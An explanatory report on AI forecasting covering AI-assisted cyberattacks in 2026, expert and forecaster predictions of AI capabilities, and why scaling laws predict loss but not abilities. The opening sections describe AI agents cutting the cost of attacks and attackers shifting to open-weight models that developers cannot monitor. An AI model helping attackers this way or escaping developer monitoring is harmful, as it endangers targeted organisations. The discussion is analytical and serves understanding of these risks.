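A simple calculation shows how this can produce a sudden rise. An attacker's expected profit from one target is

(chance of success × payment) − cost of the attempt.

An attack with a 1% chance of earning $20,000 is worth $200 on average. If it takes $500 of a skilled person's time, the attacker loses an average of $300 and has no reason to try. If an AI agent can do it for $5 with the same chance of success, the attacker gains an average of $195. Many organisations may have been safe mainly because they weren't worth attacking, and a fall in costs could expose them all at about the same time.

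Attackers using cheap open-weight models were also harder to stop than the people in Anthropic's 2025 reports, whose accounts the company could close. Johnson reported that an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let agents make decisions, and that even older open-weight models could be effective. The NCSC also blamed people who illegally resell access to commercial models. As attackers move to systems that developers can't monitor, company reports will cover a smaller share of the misuse.

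### How much of the rise AI caused

Investigators rarely see an attacker's computer, so they usually have to infer AI use from traces such as the attack's speed and thoroughness. A person using ordinary automated tools can leave similar traces, so investigators can wrongly attribute an attack to AI. The NCSC says that current agents are easy to notice, but investigators could still miss AI use if a careful attacker uses it quietly.

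As with spam, a rise in AI-assisted attacks also doesn't have to mean more attacks. The Reuters survey and the Japanese figures are useful here because they count all breaches of a certain kind, whether or not AI was involved. If breaches rise by a share r and AI causes the whole increase, then the share of current breaches that would not have happened without AI is

r/(1 + r).

For the security companies' range of 30% to 100%, this gives 23% to 50%. An eightfold rise, as in Japan, would give about 88%. These figures assume that the number of breaches would otherwise have stayed the same, which is doubtful because the British count had varied so much from year to year.

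Like SlashNext and Barracuda, the surveyed companies have a reason to emphasise the threat, though a company that was only exaggerating would have little reason to turn away paying customers. The Japanese count could overstate the number of separate attacks, because one break-in at a company that stores data for many others can produce many reports.

AI may also have contributed to attacks indirectly, through defenders. Martin quotes Horne as saying that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and that AI was helping people find them. Every published fix draws attention to a flaw that remains in systems that have not installed it. Some attacks that autumn may therefore have depended on AI-assisted security research even if the attackers used no AI.

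In 2024, the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. This is a poor test, since attacks can increase for many reasons. Anyone applying it would have attributed much of the rise from 89 to 204 serious incidents to AI, but the number then fell to 80 while AI improved. The evidence from autumn 2026 is better because attacks increased in several countries within a few months of each other, and investigators found that many of the attacks used AI agents. AI was probably a major cause, but nobody has measured how much of the increase it caused.

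### How the NCSC's forecasts did

| Forecast | Probability term | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More attacks with greater impact by January 2026 | Almost certain | Unproven: serious incidents in Britain rose, then fell |
| More effective phishing and reconnaissance by January 2026 | Almost certain | Right in experiments |
| Near-term technical help only for capable attackers | Highly likely | Doubtful by August 2025 |
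| More attacks by 2027 on systems whose owners had not installed available fixes | Almost certain | Apparently right |
| Better discovery of zero-days by skilled attackers by 2027 | Highly likely | Plausible, but the autumn attacks used known weaknesses |
| Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | No clear case, though people do much less of the work |

The NCSC was right that attackers would improve on existing methods rather than invent new ones. Its forecast about full automation is the one most likely to prove wrong. On 1 December 2026, the agency reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A test network has no staff trying to stop the intruder, so this was not an automated attack on a real organisation, but it makes such an attack more plausible.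 Whether the forecast holds will also depend on what counts as "advanced", since an agent that breaks into a neglected server unaided may not qualify.

The 2018 report identified the right mechanism, but the large rise came more than three years after the period it considered. More recent forecasts may have set dates that were too late. In June 2026, Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC expected attackers to use AI "at scale" against known vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure by 2028. The campaigns that the FBI described began about four months after that article.

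## Capability forecasts made from 2016 to 2022 and their results

Forecasts about what AI systems can do are easier to grade than forecasts about hacking, because researchers test new models and publish the scores, while nobody can count how often hackers use AI. Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers and professional forecasters made many predictions about capabilities, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a year-by-year story about the period up to 2026. Most of them underestimated how quickly language models would improve, some by much more than others.

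### Surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted. All had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel, and a few dozen respondents estimated when AI would reach each one. A milestone counted as reached once a leading laboratory could, within a year, build a system that met it, even if no laboratory chose to.

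In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the median answers with what had happened by 2023, and did the same for a nearly identical survey that Grace ran in summer 2022. The table shows some of the milestones.

| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | Year reached, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
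| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

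Alexander concluded that the 2016 forecasts looked "just right". By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median date and six later. Only one, Angry Birds, missed the date by which researchers had been 90% sure of success.

He also warned that it is hard to say when AI first achieved something. The even split is less impressive than it looks, because all six early milestones had a median forecast date of 2026 and so could not yet count as late in 2023. Of the nine milestones dated 2022 or before, only poker arrived on time. Three came up to a year late, and AI had not yet reached the other five. The researchers had expected too much of AI in the short run, mainly in games and robotics, and too little in language and programming. These errors cancel out in a simple count, but the language milestones matter most for judging what people expected of models like ChatGPT.

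Levermore (2023) scored the same survey and found that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, when the surveyed researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had predicted waits 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or two-thirds as long (0.29), so they judged the overall pace well. They were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. A forecast that expected nine successes and gave every milestone the same 28% chance would have scored about 0.22. Levermore's method rounded the researchers' probabilities down, which probably made their forecasts look slightly less accurate than they were.

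A single verdict can change the score noticeably. Levermore, who worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, later changed the verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining game moves, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The whole increase came from the verdict on explaining game moves, because the StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. Levermore also judged that AI could not yet write a good enough high school essay, whereas Alexander thought it could. Accepting Alexander's verdict would raise the score to about 0.24.

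Even the best-known success, the forecast that AI would be able to write an essay by 2023, depends on which survey answers are used. Alexander took the median date from respondents who were asked when the chance would reach 50%. Grace and colleagues combined those answers with answers to a differently worded question and published a date of 2026.

The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate. By 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before their new median dates. Any milestone reached by then would have been early, because the earliest median date was 2024, but the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away.

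AI had already reached some milestones on the 2022 list. An AI system beat top poker players in 2019, yet the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something that had already happened, but that does not explain their forecasts for the milestones that ChatGPT later met.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a waiting time that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the year. The median date for a typical milestone was three years later in 2022 than in 2016. It would not have changed if respondents had a fixed date in mind, and it would have been six years later if they had repeated the same waiting time. A habit of answering "about six years" could produce an accurate forecast in 2016 and a badly wrong one in 2022.

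Question wording had a large effect too. In 2016, one group of respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years. Another group estimated when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined forecast was 122 years. Since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, the 77-year gap is hard to justify. The second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have made full automation seem more remote.

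Asking for a probability instead of a date also changed the answers. Levermore notes that respondents gave an AI-written top-forty song a 50% chance within ten years when asked for a date, but 27.5% when asked for the probability. If changing the wording can nearly halve a probability, a milestone that arrives two or three years early is weak evidence about what researchers believed.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans had moved only from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey it moved to 2047. The date for automating every occupation fell from 2164 to 2116, so the two wordings still produced dates 69 years apart. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out since the previous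 survey, and the researchers seem to have changed their minds only after seeing them. Grace and colleagues doubt that these experts are accurate forecasters, because the wording affected their answers and they disagreed so much.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Test scores leave less room for dispute than milestones do. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a site where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

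Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and the best score at the time was 44%. MATH consists of problems from high school mathematics competitions. The best model scored 6.9%, while computer science students who tried a sample of the problems scored between 40% and 90%.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected a score of 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022, and the result was 68%. On MATH they expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. *Language models surprised us*, an article on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, says the forecasters thought even a score above 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely, so their probability for 50% must have been close to zero.

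The forecasters had expected about 52% on MATH by 2025, so the result came roughly three years early. Steinhardt had thought the forecast was too bold when he first saw it. He believed that most machine-learning researchers expected even less progress than he did, although few had written down their predictions.

Progress was slower than forecasters expected on recognising images altered to fool the model, and somewhat faster than they expected on a benchmark for recognising actions in videos. They had therefore not underestimated AI progress in every area.

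The size of the forecasting error also depended partly on luck with the deadline. Google published the MATH result, from its Minerva model, within about a day of the cut-off. Until then, the best published score was still about 7%, though the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of around 20%. If Google had waited another week, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked reasonable, or even a little high, but the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about how soon a model would reach 50%.

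Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, which might explain some of the error. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that, without this limit, the 90% range of his MMLU forecast would have included the result. But he was 90% sure that 50.3% on MATH would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without such limits. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

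Some forecasters did better in the next round. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored forecasts for June 2023 that he and others had made the previous summer. The best results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so neither was a surprise. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU score was again far outside their range. A month before their forecasts closed, Steinhardt had publicly called their median MMLU forecast of 72.5% too low.

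### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast risks to humanity and try to change each other's minds. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. Others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on world events but are usually not specialists in the subject. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

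The institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had given low probabilities to the progress AI made. One question was about AI reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The table adds Brier scores, calculated by treating each result as a yes-or-no question.

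| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts | Brier score of superforecasters | Brier score of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
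| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Answering 50% each time would have given 0.25, so both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse.

How strongly these results favour the experts depends on whether the four questions were separate tests. If they were independent, the superforecasters' chance of seeing all four results would have been

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000. The experts' figure would have been about 1 in 500, roughly 65 times higher. But they were not independent, since better language models improve scores on all these tests. At the other extreme, if the four results always came together, the chance of all four would be the chance of the least likely one, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The experts would then be ahead by a factor of less than four. The truth is somewhere in between. The tournament also reused MATH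 and MMLU from Steinhardt's contest, so it is only partly a new test of whether forecasters underestimate AI.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules do well on those. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

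The climate results suggest that optimism about technology, rather than better knowledge, may also explain some of the AI experts' advantage. Climate experts were more optimistic than superforecasters too, but this made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Climate experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did.

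### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on to 2026. He expected reality to depart from the story quickly. He also challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had proved more accurate.

| Subject | What the story described | What happened |
|---|---|---|
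| Chatbots | Entertaining but unreliable chatbots from 2022, and hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026 | Right about the product, too low on users |
| Public interest | Great excitement in 2023, then fading hype and slower growth in 2024 | Right about 2023, wrong about 2024 |
| Agents | Models that work for longer before they answer by 2025, and useful assistants in 2026 | Right, and close on timing |
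| Training of agents | Practice on video games and the board game Diplomacy | Wrong: companies mostly used programming, mathematics and web research |
| Propaganda | AI-assisted campaigns behind much of the political content on social media by 2024 | No sign of anything on this scale |
| The internet | Separate networks for rival political camps by 2026, each with its own censorship and propaganda | Wrong |
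| Computer chips | A trade battle between the United States and China, and an end to the chip shortage in 2024 | Right about the battle, which began in 2022, but the shortage got worse |

In an interview for Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo explained how he had foreseen agents. Once a model could predict text, he said, the obvious next steps were to train it to hold a conversation, then to write notes to itself while working on a problem, and then to combine several models that check each other's work. His story called these combinations "bureaucracies". He said he had reasoned through what existing technology made possible and had been lucky with the exact years.

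Social consequences were harder to work out this way. Kokotajlo's propaganda forecast cited the Georgetown study of GPT-3, which had left open whether states would choose to use such a model. He told Collier that he had basically been wrong but was unsure why. His usual explanation was that governments, companies and campaigns had adopted the technology more slowly than he had feared, but he now doubted this. He added that the true effect could be larger than anyone outside the bot farms knows. That is possible, but most of the AI-assisted influence operations that investigators have uncovered found little audience, and he had predicted changes that ordinary users would have noticed.

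An independent review, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. It rated 19 fully correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share of fully correct claims fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. Technical claims did better than claims about society. One claim that especially impressed the reviewer was that the largest training run in 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. A reader pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 model had used about 3 × 10²⁵.

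The review took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and other graders sometimes disagree with it. For example, the review counted Kokotajlo's claim that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024 among his most impressive, whereas Collier counted it as a miss. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that "He got it all right" before listing exceptions. One is that AI matched people at Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than in the story, although the human players did not know that they were playing against a machine.

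A list of the story's claims also omits developments the story never mentioned, such as AI doing original mathematics. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes AI proving dozens of theorems that summer. In the story's 2025, AI systems still produced almost no useful new ideas for safety research.

People still discuss Kokotajlo's story partly because so much of it came true, and scenarios that went wrong are easier to forget. Without a collection of equally detailed stories from 2021, nobody can say how much of his success was skill. His correct predictions about assistants, longer reasoning and heavy spending all follow from the view that language models would keep improving, so they are not independent. But he was right that the models would keep improving, at a time when most surveyed researchers expected much slower progress.

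### Why so many forecasts were too low

One possible explanation is that forecasters assumed slow trends would continue. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" observed that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and predicted that substantial progress would require new methods. This was sensible, and the tournament showed that continuing a trend is often hard to beat. Kokotajlo also extrapolated trends, but he looked at the size and cost of models rather than their test scores. Spending was growing quickly while scores on MATH had barely moved, so the forecasters' mistake was more in which trend they chose than in relying on trends.

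Many forecasters also knew little about scaling, which means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. Collier notes that training costs had already passed $100 million in 2023. AI experts started with much higher estimates than superforecasters but lowered them after talking with the superforecasters, which made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

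A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes Alexander's later review of two forecasting models based on computing power, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. According to the review, both came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, but underestimated how quickly training methods would improve. They assumed an improvement of 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes training 3.7 times as efficient, while 200% a year makes it 243 times as efficient.

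Scores on some benchmarks also stay low for a long time and then jump. A reader of Steinhardt's first review pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Competition problems might behave similarly, because a model that becomes reliable at basic algebra can suddenly solve many of them. This helps explain why forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, but it is a weaker explanation for MMLU, where models were already doing much better than guessing.

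Forecasters can allow for jumps without knowing when they will come. The same reader argued in hindsight that even a score of 80% on MATH deserved more than a 5% chance, because so few people had tried the benchmark. In their first forecasts for 2024, the tournament's superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score would exceed 55%. Steinhardt thinks they had not heard about Minerva, which had already reached 50%. Their first forecasts left almost no room for results they might have missed, though they raised them later in the tournament.

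Some of that news was secret. One participant in the tournament declined to forecast MMLU because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Outsiders had no way to know the score, but they could have considered that laboratories might have better models than they had announced.

AI may also be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened, but the margin was about 30% smaller on AI questions than on questions overall. The AI questions may just have been more difficult.

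Practice probably improves forecasts. Steinhardt did well in 2023 after studying the previous year's errors, listing possible sources of improvement and writing down probabilities instead of relying on impressions, although he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. His forecasts were judged on only two results, both produced by GPT-4, so his success was close to a single test.

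## Why loss can be predicted and abilities often cannot

While forecasters were badly underestimating scores on MATH and MMLU, developers could already predict their next model's loss quite accurately. Loss is the average error a language model makes when it predicts text, and it falls smoothly as developers use more computing power for training. But loss is a surprisingly poor predictor of when a model will be able to do the things people want it to do, such as solve problems, write essays or find flaws in software.

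### The scaling law

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it in advance. If the model gave it a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave it a 10% chance, the loss is 2.30. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

A scaling law is a formula that links loss to the resources that go into training. Researchers fit it to small models and use it to predict larger ones. The simplest version is

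L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c,

where C is the amount of computation in training, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models. The constant c is a floor. Even a perfect model could not know exactly which word a writer will choose next, so some error always remains. The rest of the loss is avoidable, and b determines how quickly it shrinks.

Suppose that a = 2, b = 0.1 and c = 1.5, and that C counts multiples of one small training run.

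| Computation | Avoidable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 3.09 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 2.76 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 2.30 |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 21% of the remaining avoidable loss. A developer who had trained only the three smallest models could fit the curve and predict a loss of 2.30 for the largest. The typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from about 3% to 10% over the whole range.

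Loss follows a regular trend partly because it is an average over a huge number of predictions. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than a particular day's. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can do, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves.

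Fitting the curve still takes skill. An influential 2020 study concluded that developers should increase the size of their models much faster than the amount of training text. A 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant developers had been training large models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to methodological details that matter most in small models.

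*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the remaining difficulty in prediction to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of text. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not fit a reliable law. With 64 combinations they got a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models are harder to tune because a smaller share of the possible settings works well. Even with good tuning, small errors in the fit grow when researchers extend the curve far beyond the data.

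### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The clearest published success is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models that had each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on some of OpenAI's own code that had been kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that training, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

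OpenAI also predicted an ability, writing short Python programs, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed) on the HumanEval benchmark. On this measure, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%, so slow early progress on a problem is visible long before a model can solve it reliably.

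This works only if the small models solve each problem at least occasionally. OpenAI therefore set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

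These were real forecasts, since OpenAI recorded them before training finished. But OpenAI chose which results to publish. The 15 missing problems matter because anyone who wants a warning about a dangerous ability is mostly interested in things that smaller models can't do at all, and OpenAI's method could not cover those.

OpenAI admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task that describes a bet, its odds and its result, and asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. Good bets sometimes lose, so the answer depends on the odds, not the result. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones did worse than smaller ones. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did much better.

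### Tasks that need every step to be right

Many tasks give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is then p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
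| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the success rate stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A model with 60% accuracy per token would have a better than even chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. Its developers might conclude that it had no ability, even though it was already getting most of each answer right.

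*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) connects this calculation to the scaling law. If a model's loss on each token of the answer is L, its chance of getting a token right is e^(−L), and its chance of getting all n tokens right is e^(−nL). A smooth fall in loss can therefore produce a sudden rise in test scores, and the rise is sharper for longer answers.

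GPT-3's arithmetic looks like an example. Ganguli and colleagues note that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, the accuracy per digit would have been below 22% for the small versions, then 43%, then 93%. That is still fast progress, but a forecaster who saw the per-digit figures for the small and 13-billion-parameter versions would have had much more reason to expect the full model's result.

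The assumption that errors are independent is wrong in practice, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge. A model may get every token right or every token wrong depending on whether it understands the question. Hacking into a network also takes many steps in a row, but an agent can often notice a failed step and try again, so its overall success rate may be much higher than the product of the success rates for each step. Still, a modest improvement in reliability at each step can turn an agent that nearly always fails into a useful one.

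### The effect of wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict even though each question needs only one choice, so long answers can't be the reason. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that these scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers as well as the correct one. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than each of the wrong ones.

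For example, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 2% and three wrong answers 1% each, with the rest going to words that are not among the options. It would get the question right, because the correct answer is the most probable option. A larger model might give the correct answer 5% but a plausible wrong answer 6%. It would get the question wrong, even though it gave the correct answer more than twice the probability that the small model did.

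The researchers tested this on five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' scores followed the amount of computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions showed a strong correlation (above 0.75) when they scored models by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. The share fell to about 40% when they divided that probability by the total for all the options, and fell further when they counted only whether the model was right.

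The researchers also tried a version of the Brier score, a smoother measure that takes account of the model's confidence. This did not solve the problem, because the score still depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. They suggested that forecasters might need separate scaling laws for wrong answers. The study covered only fairly small models, with at most 13 billion parameters, so it does not show how much the problem affects the largest models.

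### Abilities that people add or discover after training

The loss in a scaling law comes from pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. The model's abilities also depend on how people prompt it, how they train it further, which tools they give it, and how long they let it work on an answer. Researchers can improve all of these without changing the original model's loss.

According to Bowman, GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt seems to have been discovered only after training. Its ability to do better on hard problems by writing out its reasoning was discovered several months after its public release. A forecast that correctly predicted GPT-3's scores on the day OpenAI finished it would therefore have been too low a year later, although the model was the same.

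These techniques can also help large models more than small ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. In another, extra training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved much larger ones. A developer who tried either technique only on small models would have abandoned it. But size was not the whole explanation, because other researchers soon got small models of a different design to follow instructions.

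*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar amounts of training computation can differ widely in ability because of what developers do after pretraining. Since 2024, the largest surprises of this kind have come from models that reason at length before answering. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) cites the resulting jump in mathematics scores as a change that extending earlier trends would have missed.

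### Uses that nobody thinks to test

Forecasters can only predict scores on tests that exist. Ganguli and colleagues, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, argued that whole areas of a model's ability can stay unknown until someone happens to ask it for something that reveals them. People can type anything into a language model, and its developers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

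Their example was the storytelling game AI Dungeon. Players found prompts that got it to discuss any subject, which gave them most of GPT-3's abilities. Nassim Dehouche used the game to write an academic essay. Someone evaluating AI Dungeon as a storytelling program would have had no reason to check whether it helped students cheat.

Ganguli and colleagues also tried two uses that few people had considered for language models at the time. Larger models were better at recommending products, with very little training for the task. The researchers also asked models to predict whether people arrested in Florida would commit another crime, using records of more than 7,000 defendants. The researchers thought nobody should use a language model for this, and chose it to show that a model can develop a harmful use that nobody intended.

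In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of things that AI could and could not do. Erdil points out that it omitted answering questions, understanding written passages, generating images, programming and mathematics, which were among AI's most important abilities by 2025. Even a perfect forecast of progress on every item in the table would have missed most of what happened.

Bowman compares training a larger model to buying a "mystery box", because a company can be confident of getting something valuable without knowing what. Ganguli and colleagues thought this combination would speed up development. Predictable loss makes a large training run a safer investment, so companies keep building models whose specific abilities they can't foresee.

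### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay close to random guessing as models grow, then rise well above it. The researchers collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic, answering questions in Persian and unscrambling words. By their definition, nobody can predict such an ability by extending the scores of smaller models alone.

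One of their examples shows that experts can misread the cause when larger models don't improve. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's basic design was responsible. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, and it did clearly better than guessing, so the design had not been the obstacle.

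Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures. One gives credit only for an answer that matches the correct text exactly, and the other only for picking the right option. The 92% figure is weaker evidence for their argument if most of the tests used those two measures anyway.

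The experiments in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" are more convincing. The paper rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by counting wrong digits instead of checking whether the whole answer was right, and the same answers then showed smooth improvement with model size. When the models were given many more problems, even the small models got some completely right, so the apparent zeros had partly been a result of short tests. The paper also made image-processing models seem to gain abilities suddenly, just by scoring them more strictly.

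Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks, they found that the models' loss on the correct answers was falling while their scores were still no better than guessing. But they could not predict from this the model size at which scores would start to rise. They also thought a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because some occurred on multiple-choice tasks.

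Later work supports that doubt. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on MMLU and a test of common sense, and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also describes cases where researchers trained the same model several times from different random starting points and the results fell into two separate groups instead of spreading evenly.

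Snell and colleagues also point out that the abrupt measure is often the one people care about. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong character may not run. But some kinds of misuse can succeed despite errors. A spam message with a clumsy sentence can still get clicks, and a student can correct a few mistakes in a generated essay. The threshold argument therefore applies much better to hacking than to spam or cheating.

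Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo seem to be right about the cause of many jumps, and their work gives forecasters good reason to look for a measure that moves before the final score does. But "mirage" is a misleading word for what they found, because a jump in the number of correct answers is real for the people who use the answers, even if a smoother quantity underlies it. Forecasters with the smooth measure also still need to know how to convert it into the score that matters.

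### Better ways to predict abilities

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such conversions work. In 46 tasks from an earlier study, they found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, had no trend, or got worse as loss improved.

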